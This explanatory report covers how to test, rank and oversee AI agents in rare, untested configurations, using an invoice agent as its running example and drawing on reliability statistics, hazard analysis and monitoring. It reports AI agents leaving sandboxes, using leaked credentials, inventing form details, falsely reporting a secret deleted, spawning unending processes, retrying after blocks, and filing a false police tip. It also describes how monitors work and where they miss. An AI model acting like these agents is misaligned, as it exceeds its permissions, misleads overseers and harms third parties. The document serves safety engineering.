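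Measuring the elicitation probabilities also takes a lot of compute for agents. Measuring a probability of one in 1,000 with any precision takes several thousand runs of the same invoice. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on inputs that clearly aren't among the riskiest. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using rare-event sampling to estimate the probabilities. Angell and colleagues used their importance sampling estimates to predict the average and worst-case harm on new queries.

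### Inputs from a configuration nobody tested

The forecast depends on test and deployment inputs coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They hope that past use or a small trial will often be representative, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people use models in new settings.

This assumption fails when the tests leave out a configuration. If every test session had an approval step, extending the line to a million sessions predicts only the worst result in a million sessions that also have one. Importance sampling and deployment simulation have the same limitation.

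The forecast can also fail when the configuration is in use but rare. If one session in 100,000 uses it, a random test set of 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of including it, so the ten highest scores will almost certainly come from other configurations. In the table above, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 invoices was 2.1%, but any invoice run in the dangerous combination would have a failure rate of 10%.

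*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reproduced this problem in a game where a model must keep a password secret. The strongest attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecasts were too low. When the researchers drew test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the other families, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

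Forecasts were also too low for prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tried, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Forecasts tended to be too high in Jones and colleagues' experiments, where one model had written all the queries for a substance from the same instructions. Real prompts are more varied, so a small test set is more likely to miss a dangerous kind of prompt.

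Test inputs that resemble real ones on average can still give a poor estimate of the worst failures in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two distributions that are almost identical by standard measures can differ by any amount in their worst cases. For example, adding one dangerous session to every 100,000 can determine the worst session while barely changing the average.

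They propose training the model so that its highest scores do fall on the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them only on new inputs of the kinds used in training. The method therefore offers little help with a configuration that nobody thought to include. Training against a risk score may also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the result with measurements not used in training.

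The company can use the forecast more safely by applying it within one configuration. It would keep the payments connector, the missing approval step and the compacted context the same throughout, measure the elicitation probabilities of several hundred varied invoices, and extrapolate to the number it expects to process in that configuration. The forecast would then extend from some invoices to more of the same sort, which is much closer to what Jones and colleagues tested.

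### The older argument about very low failure rates

Software engineers debated the limits of testing long before language models existed. A widely cited requirement for civil aircraft systems allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that testing could not demonstrate such a low rate for complex software.

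They considered an assessor who has no prior knowledge of a program and has watched it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is only 50%. To have a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, an assessor would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

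Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait, on average, 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing each fault and continuing to test gives diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini took from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the repair is weaker evidence afterwards. Replacing an agent's model is a much larger change than repairing one fault, so it weakens the old record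 more.

Littlewood and Strigini also stressed that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its failure rate in another. The large differences in results between scaffolds in recent studies suggest that such predictions are at least as hard for AI agents.

### What evaluators can still establish

The argument is weaker when the required failure rate is not so low. The company in the original example makes only 100 payments a year without approval in a compacted context. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, it would send one wrong payment a century on average. Showing that the rate is below this takes 30,000 runs without a failure, which at $2 each would cost $60,000, an expensive but possible test. A developer whose customers made a billion such payments would expect 100,000 wrong ones at the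 same rate. It would therefore need a far lower rate, which testing could not establish.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they had set a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly in tests. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, meeting their aircraft target would take 1.3 years of testing instead of more than a million. The invoice agent has some of this advantage, since 30,000 test runs would represent 300 years of its riskiest payments.

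Faster computers have made long tests easier since 1993, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that other doubts then become more important. The test software may not behave like the real system, and the method for judging outputs may be wrong. If an AI grader raises a false alarm once in 1,000 runs and the agent fails once in 100,000, the grader will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure. People can check the alarms, but they won't see the failures the grader misses.

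Assessors also rarely start from complete ignorance. They may know how the developer built the system and how earlier versions performed. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how to turn an expert's limited confidence into a cautious claim. Later work on conservative Bayesian inference combines such confidence with test results and assumes the worst about anything the expert has not specified.

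Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the invoice agent's failure rate is at most one in 10,000. In the worst case, the agent always fails if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next payment could be as high as about one in 100. A run of successes quickly makes very high failure rates implausible, and after 1,000 clean runs the worst-case chance is only slightly above one in 10,000. An assessor with no prior knowledge would need about 10,000 clean runs to reach the same figure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that high prior confidence could make testing self-driving cars feasible.

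Most of the assurance in this example comes from the expert's 99% confidence, so the claim depends on how good the reasons for that confidence are. If the expert were only 90% sure, the tests would have to remove ten times as much doubt. Littlewood and Strigini accept a strong prior belief only if it has a scientific basis. Such a basis is hard to find for an AI agent in a new configuration, because good results in other configurations may not carry over.

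Evidence from real use can add to the tests. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe earlier work in which a developer starts with limited use and expands it as the failure-free record grows. Their own analysis of self-driving cars shows that if a log gives the number of failures but not their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even after trying to allow for the missing detail. The invoice agent's log should therefore record, from the first day of use, whether each failure was a late payment or a wrong one.

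## Finding and ranking the configurations to test next

Statistical limits and forecasts apply only to configurations that somebody has chosen to run. The invoice agent has 864 configurations, and the company may be able to test about a dozen thoroughly. The company needs a way to find the dangerous ones and decide which to test first.

### Working back from a loss

Hazard analysis starts with an outcome the company wants to prevent and works back to the conditions that allow it. One form, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is common in aviation and in work on self-driving cars. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that the analyst first lists losses (real-world outcomes) and hazards (system states that can lead to losses). The analyst then maps how each part of the system controls the others, looks for control actions that could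 be unsafe, and describes how each could cause a loss. Checking the components one by one isn't enough, because a loss can occur even when every component works properly.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to agents. They list the people an agent affects, ask what each of them values, and define a possible loss for each value. Then they work out what behaviour could cause each loss and decide which losses are serious enough to need a safety requirement. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment, then reveals the appointment in an email to colleagues. The agent leaks private information by combining two actions that are harmless alone, reading a calendar and sending an email.

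One possible loss for the invoice agent is a payment to the wrong account, which requires the payments connector and write permission. In 72 configurations the agent has both and needs no approval. In 24 of those the context is compacted, so a summary may have dropped a payment hold. This narrows the 864 configurations to 24, which differ only in system prompt, model version, network and safeguards. The company still shouldn't ignore the 72 configurations in which a clerk approves each payment because, as Doshi and colleagues point out, people who receive too many confirmation requests get used to them and stop paying attention.

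Hazard analysis can't find a loss that nobody lists or a condition missing from the system description. To anticipate Anthropic's incidents, an analyst would have had to imagine an exercise that was both impossible to solve and connected to the internet by mistake. A language model can help list these losses and conditions, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) warns that such a tool needs its own hazard analysis. For example, somebody could steer the results by tampering with the system description.

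### Logs and connector inventories

Comparing usage logs with a connector inventory can reveal configurations to test. The logs record how often each configuration occurs, while the inventory lists everything each agent can do, including things it has never done. If the inventory includes a payments connector that never appears in the logs, the company has no record of how the agent uses it, and the first request to use it could come at any time.

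An inventory may leave out some of the things a connector can do. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. Doshi and colleagues describe its tool labels as minimal and optional, and propose compulsory labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output. Without such labels, a company would have to check for itself whether a connector called "supplier records" also lets the agent change a supplier's bank details.

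Logs contain little about rare conditions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adds that privacy rules limit what developers can record and that users report only some of their problems. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, give the example of a safety system that shuts down an industrial plant. If the conditions for a shutdown have occurred ten times since the plant opened, the logs provide ten realistic tests. Engineers should usually run all ten, but they need another source of tests to reach high confidence.

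Software can also find places to test by talking to an agent. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a tool that needs only the agent's chat window. It holds a series of conversations, maps the steps the agent goes through, and marks the points where the agent should check something before continuing. It then returns to each point and tries to get past the check, for instance by insisting on a cancellation that the agent has just refused. On four customer-service agents, its tests covered an average of 39 to 46 distinct checks per agent. But it can't detect anything the agent does without mentioning it in the chat, such as paying an invoice twice.

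### Incidents and near misses

An incident record proves that a dangerous combination can occur. Near misses, in which something stopped a failure before it did harm, are often more common than incidents. If clerks rejected 5 of the agent's last 1,000 proposed payments for having the wrong account, the agent might send about one payment in 200 to the wrong account once the company removes the approval step. The true rate could be higher, since clerks miss some errors.

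One company's records will seldom include the rarest faults. Zhao describes Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. A company running such a product for ten years would have about a 0.2% chance of encountering any particular such fault. A developer with 5,000 customers could expect a report of it about once a year, so the company should ask the developer for incident records as well as keeping its own.

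Counting the faults found is a poor way to judge a test programme, because removing many rare faults can prevent fewer failures than removing one common fault. Zhao calculates that removing 100 faults that each cause a failure every 5,000 years would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

### Open-ended trials

Hazard analysis, logs and incident records all depend on what people have already imagined or experienced. In an open-ended trial, testers give an agent realistic tools and time, and watch for problems nobody specified in advance.

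In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of live agents. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had their own email accounts, a shared chat server, stored memories and command-line access. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches and wrote up eleven case studies of failures.

In one case, someone other than the agent's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. With that person's agreement, it eventually wiped its local email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the online mailbox. In another case, two agents told to respond to each other kept doing so for at least nine days. Agents also turned brief monitoring requests into background programs with no end point.

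These failures depended on a missing tool, who was giving the instructions, and how long the agents had been running. Shapira and colleagues argue that existing safety tests are often too constrained to capture such conditions. The invoice agent's seven settings don't include them either. The company could add a test in which a supplier asks the agent to cancel a duplicate invoice but the agent has no way to do so.

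The trial was meant only to show that such failures exist. The researchers were deliberately adversarial, and the agent software was at an early stage, with scheduled tasks that often failed to run. The cases are useful as candidates for testing, but they don't provide failure rates for the ranking.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend giving agents a few long, real tasks and reading the logs closely. In their first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. A test that checked only whether the app was published would have recorded a success.

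The logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, although it had earlier asked for help with a different problem. The researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. An invoice agent under pressure at the end of the month might similarly make up a missing purchase order number.

Without being asked, the agent also had helper agents check Apple's decision and shortened its own memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The trial therefore ended in a different configuration from the one the researchers had set up. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such trials are hard to repeat and too small to compare models reliably. This one cost about $1,000, so a company could afford a few, but somebody would also have to read the logs.

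### Ranking before the failure rate is known

Once the company has a list of candidates, it can rank them by expected loss. Suppose 60% of sessions are read-only, one in 1,000 of these gives a clerk a wrong answer, and each wrong answer wastes $5 of the clerk's time. Suppose also that payments without approval in a compacted context still occur in one session in 100,000 and fail one time in ten, but the company now pays larger invoices, so each failure costs $200,000.

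Read-only: 0.6 × 0.001 × $5 = $0.003 per session

Rare payments: 0.00001 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $0.20 per session

The rare configuration has an expected loss about 67 times larger. But the company can't know the configuration's failure rate before testing it, and an optimistic guess would put it at the bottom of the list. It is safer to use the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence.

upper bound on expected loss = share of use × upper limit on failure rate × loss per failure

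The upper limit on the failure rate is 100% for an untested configuration and 3/n after n runs without a failure, as explained in the previous section. The table applies these limits to four of the agent's configurations.

| Configuration | Share of use | Loss per failure | Untested | After 30 clean runs | After 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, no approval, compacted context | 0.001% | $200,000 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $0.02 |
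| Emails to suppliers, no approval | 1% | $500 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Draft entries, long context | 5% | $20 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Read-only | 60% | $5 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $0.03 |

If all four were new, the emails would come first and the read-only sessions second. But the company has plenty of experience with read-only sessions. If its records contain 60 failures in 60,000 of them, the upper limit on their failure rate is about one in 800 and the bound is less than $0.004. The read-only sessions then drop to last, and the rare payments move up to second.

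### When to stop testing

The same calculation gives a stopping rule. The company chooses the largest expected loss per session that it will accept from any one configuration. It tests the configuration with the highest bound in a small batch, recalculates, and repeats until every bound is at or below the limit. If no failures occur, the number of runs needed is

n = 3 × share of use × loss per failure ÷ accepted loss per session

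With a limit of $0.02, the payments need 300 clean runs, the emails 750 and the drafts 150. At $2 a run, all 1,200 would cost $2,400. The read-only configuration needs no runs, and neither does any configuration whose share of use multiplied by its loss is already below the limit. For example, a configuration that occurs once in ten million sessions and could lose $100,000 has a bound of $0.01 before any testing.

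If one payment in ten fails, the chance that the first 30 runs all succeed is only about 4%, so the company would probably see a failure. It could then fix the fault and start counting again, or keep the approval step.

Clean runs become less informative as they accumulate. At 100,000 sessions a year, going from 30 to 300 clean runs costs $540 and lowers the upper bound on payment losses from $20,000 a year to $2,000. Going from 300 to 3,000 costs another $5,400 and lowers it by only $1,800. The runs don't prevent losses by themselves, but on these figures, the company should probably move on to another configuration after about 300.

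Littlewood and Strigini advise leaving hand-picked tests out of the calculation, though a cautious assessor may include the ones that fail. The company should also add up the bounds across configurations. If all 864 had a bound of $0.02, the total would be $17.28 per session. Adding the bounds overstates the risk, but a total that large would be a reason to set the limit lower.

Zhao proposes a similar rule for a customer-support chatbot. A company would accept a new version only if the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of serious failures was below 2.5%. If testing found no serious failures, the company would need just over 120 independent conversations to meet this threshold. The threshold is only an illustration, but stating it before testing makes it harder for the company to stop testing as soon as the results look good.

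### Operational profiles

Software engineers have long divided up their tests based on how a system is used. An operational profile lists the tasks a system performs and the probability of each. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic way to build one at AT&T Bell Labs. His later StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, describes a call-forwarding service with 500 test cases, 85 of which went to handling fax calls because that task made up 17% of use.

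If the company divided 500 tests purely in proportion to use, the rare payments would receive 0.005 of a test, or effectively none. Musa therefore adjusts how often the tests run to account for critical operations. Littlewood and Strigini recommend stricter reliability requirements for functions whose failures are more severe, which automatically increases the number of tests those functions need.

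They are much more doubtful about giving extra tests to whatever seems most likely to fail. Research has found that widely accepted signs of risky software can be misleading, and adjusting the tests on a wrong hunch can give worse results than not adjusting them. This is a good reason to rank untested configurations by the upper bound, which requires estimates of use and loss but not of the failure rate.

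The estimate of use can also be wrong. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) shows that the best test plan for one operational profile may do badly under another. The company can repeat its ranking using the highest plausible share of use for each configuration. If 50,000 logged sessions include none of the rare payments, their share could be as high as 6 in 100,000 under the 3/n rule. The untested bound would then be $12 instead of $2, and the payments would move ahead of the emails in the ranking.

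*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a related process that continues as use changes. Testers update their estimates, find the parts of the profile where a change would increase risk the most, and test those more. For the invoice agent, the month-end rush would be an obvious time to check whether the shares have changed.

### Hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed

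A ranking can include only configurations that somebody has found. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, deals with this problem directly for the car industry. It covers driving functions that can cause harm even though no part has broken, such as an emergency braking system that brakes with nothing in the way.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). Manufacturers have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the goal for unknown scenarios as evidence that a car is sufficiently unlikely to encounter any more unsafe ones.

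For this evidence, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and running long tests with a fleet of cars, followed by monitoring after release. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, show how manufacturers can turn an acceptable risk into an amount of testing. In the standard's example, automatic braking must not cause unnecessary stops more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Traffic statistics give the average distance between collisions:

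distance per collision = total distance driven ÷ number of rear-end collisions

If that distance were one million kilometres, a manufacturer would need about three million kilometres without an unnecessary stop to show, with 95% confidence, that the system meets the target. The calculation is the same as for the invoice agent, with kilometres in place of runs.

The company could apply the idea by reserving part of its budget for open-ended trials. If 300 sessions that resemble normal use reveal no new kind of hazard, probably fewer than 1% of sessions contain one that the reviewers would recognise. At 100,000 sessions a year, up to 1,000 could still contain one. The car industry has the same difficulty. Betschinske and colleagues found that the test distances required for highly automated cars become impractical, and that no alternative can fully replace road testing. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity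 threats, so it offers no guidance on forged invoices.

### Objections to ranking by expected loss

The loss figures are guesses. A company can look up its largest invoice, but it can't easily put a price on a leaked medical record or a supplier's lost trust. Even large errors often leave the ranking unchanged. In the example with known failure rates, the $200,000 estimate would have to be 67 times too high before the read-only sessions ranked above the rare payments. When two bounds are close, their order means little and the company should test both. The number of runs required by the stopping rule is proportional to the loss estimate, so if the estimate is a third of the true loss, the company will do only a third of the runs it needs.

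Catastrophic losses cause more trouble, because whoever proposes the most frightening scenario could use up the whole test budget. Suppose someone suggests a failure that would cost $1 billion, in a configuration used once in ten million sessions. Its untested bound is $100 per session, far above any other in the table, and the stopping rule requires 15,000 clean runs.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest avoiding this by setting separate targets for different classes of severity. The company would give each class its own budget and rank configurations within it, so a possible catastrophe would no longer compete with routine errors for the same test runs. Testing is the wrong response to some losses. Doshi and colleagues argue that certain actions should be blocked outright, because even a small chance of them is unacceptable. A fixed limit of $10,000 on payments without approval would cut the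 rare payments' bound from $2 to $0.10 before any tests, provided the agent couldn't evade it by splitting a payment.

Another objection is that teams tend to test for the last incident. A recent failure is easy to picture, and managers want to know that it won't happen again. Some of this attention is justified, since a fault that has already caused a failure is more likely to be a common one. The ranking also limits how long this attention lasts, because each clean run after the repair lowers the bound for the configuration involved, until that configuration ranks below untested ones. Before then, the company can use hazard analysis to look for other configurations that could have led to the same loss. For example, if the agent paid a duplicate invoice after a timeout, it might also send a duplicate order or refund through another connector.

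## Oversight and contingency for untested configurations

Even after careful testing, most of the invoice agent's 864 configurations will remain untested. The company can keep the agent out of some of them, limit what it can do in others, and prepare for the failures that still occur.

Anthropic changed its own testing along these lines after the cybersecurity incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else kept the models off the internet. The company concluded that it also needed explicit limits in the prompt, a way to verify that the environment was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene while a model was working.

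Extra layers of oversight help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a check of the environment misses one open connection in ten, and a monitor misses one in ten attempts to use such a connection. If the misses are unrelated, one case in 100 gets past both. If the same odd condition causes both to miss, as many as one in ten could get through. This is a greater concern in untested configurations, because nobody has seen how the layers behave there.

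### A register of approved configurations

A register lists the configurations in which the agent may act alone. Each entry gives the values of all seven settings, the number and date of the test runs, the results, and any limits such as a maximum payment. Before a high-stakes action, software compares the agent's current settings with the register. If no entry matches, the software blocks the action or sends it to a named person for approval.

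The company would need to run the comparison before every payment, not only at the start of a session, because a session that begins with a fresh context may have a compacted one by the afternoon.

The agent can pay without approval in 72 configurations. The 12-test covering array includes one of these, and the suggested thirteenth test adds another. Even if both had enough clean runs to qualify for an entry, the agent would need a clerk's approval to pay in the other 70. It could still read invoices and draft entries.

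A register fails if it omits a setting that matters, as the seven settings omit whether a practice copy has loaded. It also fails if the software reads the intended settings instead of the ones in force. Because an agent can sometimes change its own permissions or another agent's, agents must not be able to alter the register or the software that enforces it. Anthropic is building a related control to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with protections weaker than its new ones.

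The company also needs to know what each connector really does before it approves an entry. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, propose checking a tool before admitting it and again each time the agent uses it. To decide on admission, their software gathers up to four kinds of evidence:

1. the tool's own description, which it treats as untrusted
2. the tool's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection
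3. the tool's effects in a mock run
4. the tool's source code

The software turns this evidence into a list of facts and applies written rules to them. One example rule blocks any tool that can both run commands and reach the network. While the agent is working, further rules depend on its task and earlier actions. Sending an email is usually harmless, but it may not be if the agent has just read a supplier's bank details.

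Ravindran and Deochake tried this on 16 tools, half of which contained hidden malicious code. Using the first three kinds of evidence, the rules sorted 14 of the 16 tools correctly (88%). The other published score suggests that both mistakes were malicious tools that the rules let in. Adding the source code exposed more dangerous behaviour, but the rules then blocked more harmless tools. The rules also judged all 20 test scenarios for tools in use correctly. This was a small trial on cases the researchers had prepared, so it supports the design more than the exact scores.

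### Retesting after a change

An entry in the register describes the agent as it was on the day of the test. Software can detect later changes by computing a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the model version, the prompt, a tool description or a safeguard setting. When the fingerprint no longer matches, the entry lapses and the approval step applies again until somebody reruns the tests.

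The fingerprint can't detect a change on somebody else's servers. The supplier of the payments connector might change how the connector handles timeouts without updating its description. To catch this, the company could run a few invoices with known answers through a sealed copy each morning and compare the results with those answers. The copy would have to use the supplier's current software, or the test would miss the change too.

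Anthropic's review of its training environments shows how such a process can fall behind. By spring 2026, the company was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one flagged. In April it paused all changes to its production training environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before use. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Even so, human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

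Retesting may cost more than it saves. Repeating 300 runs at $2 each after every change to the month-end prompt would cost the company $31,200 a year if the prompt changed weekly and $7,200 if it changed monthly. Even the lower figure is nearly as much as the $8,000 expected loss from the agent's riskiest payments in the original example. With only 100 such payments a year, having a clerk continue to approve them is much cheaper.

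### Checking the environment before a run

Since the incidents, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. The only permitted connection is to the model, and the access keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.

The evaluator should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This trial should run under close human supervision, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. It is more informative than reading the settings because it tests the barrier itself. But it can only reveal weaknesses that the model is able to find and exploit, so the trial should be repeated for a stronger model.

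Another rule is to confirm that the exercise has a solution. A model that can't finish a task often looks for another route, as happened in the cybersecurity exercises. For the invoice agent, a tester would check that every test invoice has a matching supplier, unless the purpose is to see what the agent does without one.

Anthropic also wants every prompt to list the permitted targets and actions, and to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false. In the incidents, the false statement may have done harm by leading models to doubt that the systems they reached were real. An instruction alone is still a weak safeguard, since models sometimes misread or ignore instructions.

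These rules don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, so the company with the invoice agent would have to adopt its own. It could start every test by trying to reach the live payment service from the test machine, and cancel the test if the attempt succeeded.

### Releasing access in stages

A developer can release a model to a few organisations first and watch for problems before admitting more. Both OpenAI and Anthropic do this, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A US executive order of June 2, 2026 also asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with certain advanced models before other trusted partners receive them, as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* explains. An earlier plan allowed 90 days.

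Early users may have little in common with later ones. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected organisations so they could fix security weaknesses. Their experience would reveal little about how Mythos handles month-end invoices. The federal scheme is also narrow, because its tests focus on hacking ability.

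The company would set the invoice agent's stages by how much damage a mistake could do. At first the agent might only prepare payments for a clerk to send. Later it could pay familiar suppliers up to $500 each, with a daily total of $2,000 and a one-day delay during which a payment could be cancelled. Larger payments would still go to a clerk. If the agent made all 100 of its riskiest payments under the $500 limit and failed once in 500, the expected loss would be at most $100 a year, compared with $8,000 in the original example.

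A few months without a failure would not give the company enough evidence to lift the limits. Showing a failure rate below one in 500 requires 1,500 payments without a failure, which would take 15 years at 100 payments a year. For a rare configuration, a staged release mainly keeps losses small, so the evidence for lifting the limits has to come from deliberate tests.

### Monitoring and blocking

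While an agent is running, a monitor can stop a dangerous action before it happens. Anthropic's new monitor looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively. When it detects any of these, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A slower kind of monitor reviews the record afterwards. It can uncover a pattern over many sessions, but too late to prevent the loss of money.

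In its September assessment, Anthropic ran several existing monitors on the records of three of the four incidents to see how the monitors would have responded.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
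| Later review of the record | Probably missed | Flagged | Flagged |

The cybersecurity classifiers look best in the table, but they would have stopped the exercises near the start, probably because the instructions described a hacking task. Even when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each record. Unlike these classifiers, Anthropic's new monitor has a narrow enough target that testers can leave it on during hacking exercises.

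Auto mode, a product feature, checks an agent's proposed actions unless a rule already allows them. After a denial, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the software asks the user what to do. If denials were independent, three consecutive actions would all be denied about 29% of the time for Mythos 5, 17% for Opus 4.7 and 0.03% for the internal model. Real denials probably come in clusters, so the chances may be higher, but a user would have been far less likely to be asked about the internal model's actions.

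A block also has to change what the agent does next. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone after being blocked. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic expects auto mode would have stopped the harm in both of those incidents, but it didn't test how often Mythos 5 would eventually get around a block.

Anthropic reports that its new live monitor reliably catches the behaviour in the incidents. Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic also tested its latest measures on the milder cases it disclosed in October, and they blocked every one. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic built the measures after it knew about at least some of the failures, so blocking those is weaker evidence that the measures will block new ones. All monitors have blind spots, which may be larger in conditions unlike those the designers had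 in mind.

The invoice agent could use a simpler monitor for its most costly mistake. Ordinary software can hold any payment to an account whose details changed in the past 30 days, without judging what the agent intended. If nobody answers the alert because it is night or the last day of the month, the payment should stay on hold.

### Responding to a failure

When a failure gets through, someone needs the authority to act without calling a meeting first. Each of the five steps in the response can go wrong.

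1. **Stop the agent, along with any others in the same configuration.** Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents, and briefly paused its own. A stop command can itself be broken, as the early version of Opus 4.6 found when it tried to end its exercise. The company should practise stopping the invoice agent halfway through a batch of payments.
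2. **Revoke its credentials.** Cancelling the agent's passwords and access keys prevents it from continuing by another route. It doesn't cancel credentials that the agent has picked up elsewhere. Only the owner could cancel the leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.
3. **Roll back to an earlier version.** In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model after signs that it was learning to cheat, and resumed from an earlier copy. Effects outside the company are harder to reverse. The public software library removed Mythos 5's harmful package in less than an hour, but outside systems had already installed it.
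4. **Notify the people affected.** For a wrong payment, the bank comes first, because it may still be able to recall the money. Anthropic notified each government agency involved in the October cases and briefed the White House, reports Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*.
5. **Add a test.** Anthropic has made its three recreated scenarios a standard part of testing before release. After the false police tip, it also ended the automated process that had produced the tip and added a validation check for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

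Rolling back can also put the agent into an untested configuration. If the company restores last month's model but the payments connector has changed since then, nobody has tested that pair. The register should apply to the restored version too.

### How long failures go unnoticed

None of these steps can begin until somebody notices the failure, and in 2026 that often took months.

| Failure | Happened | Found |
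|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August |
| Earliest of the three incidents reported in July | April | July |
| Visa applications submitted to the US State Department | May and August | Late September |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 |

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler gives the April date and says that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about the open connection until extra monitoring revealed it. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models submitted 20 visa applications through a public form while under test, and that the department processed none of them.

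The false tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police. Faster notification could therefore have shortened the delay by at most nine days. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

As with replays, a random sample of records would include few of the cases that matter most. The company could instead review its 100 riskiest payments within a day.

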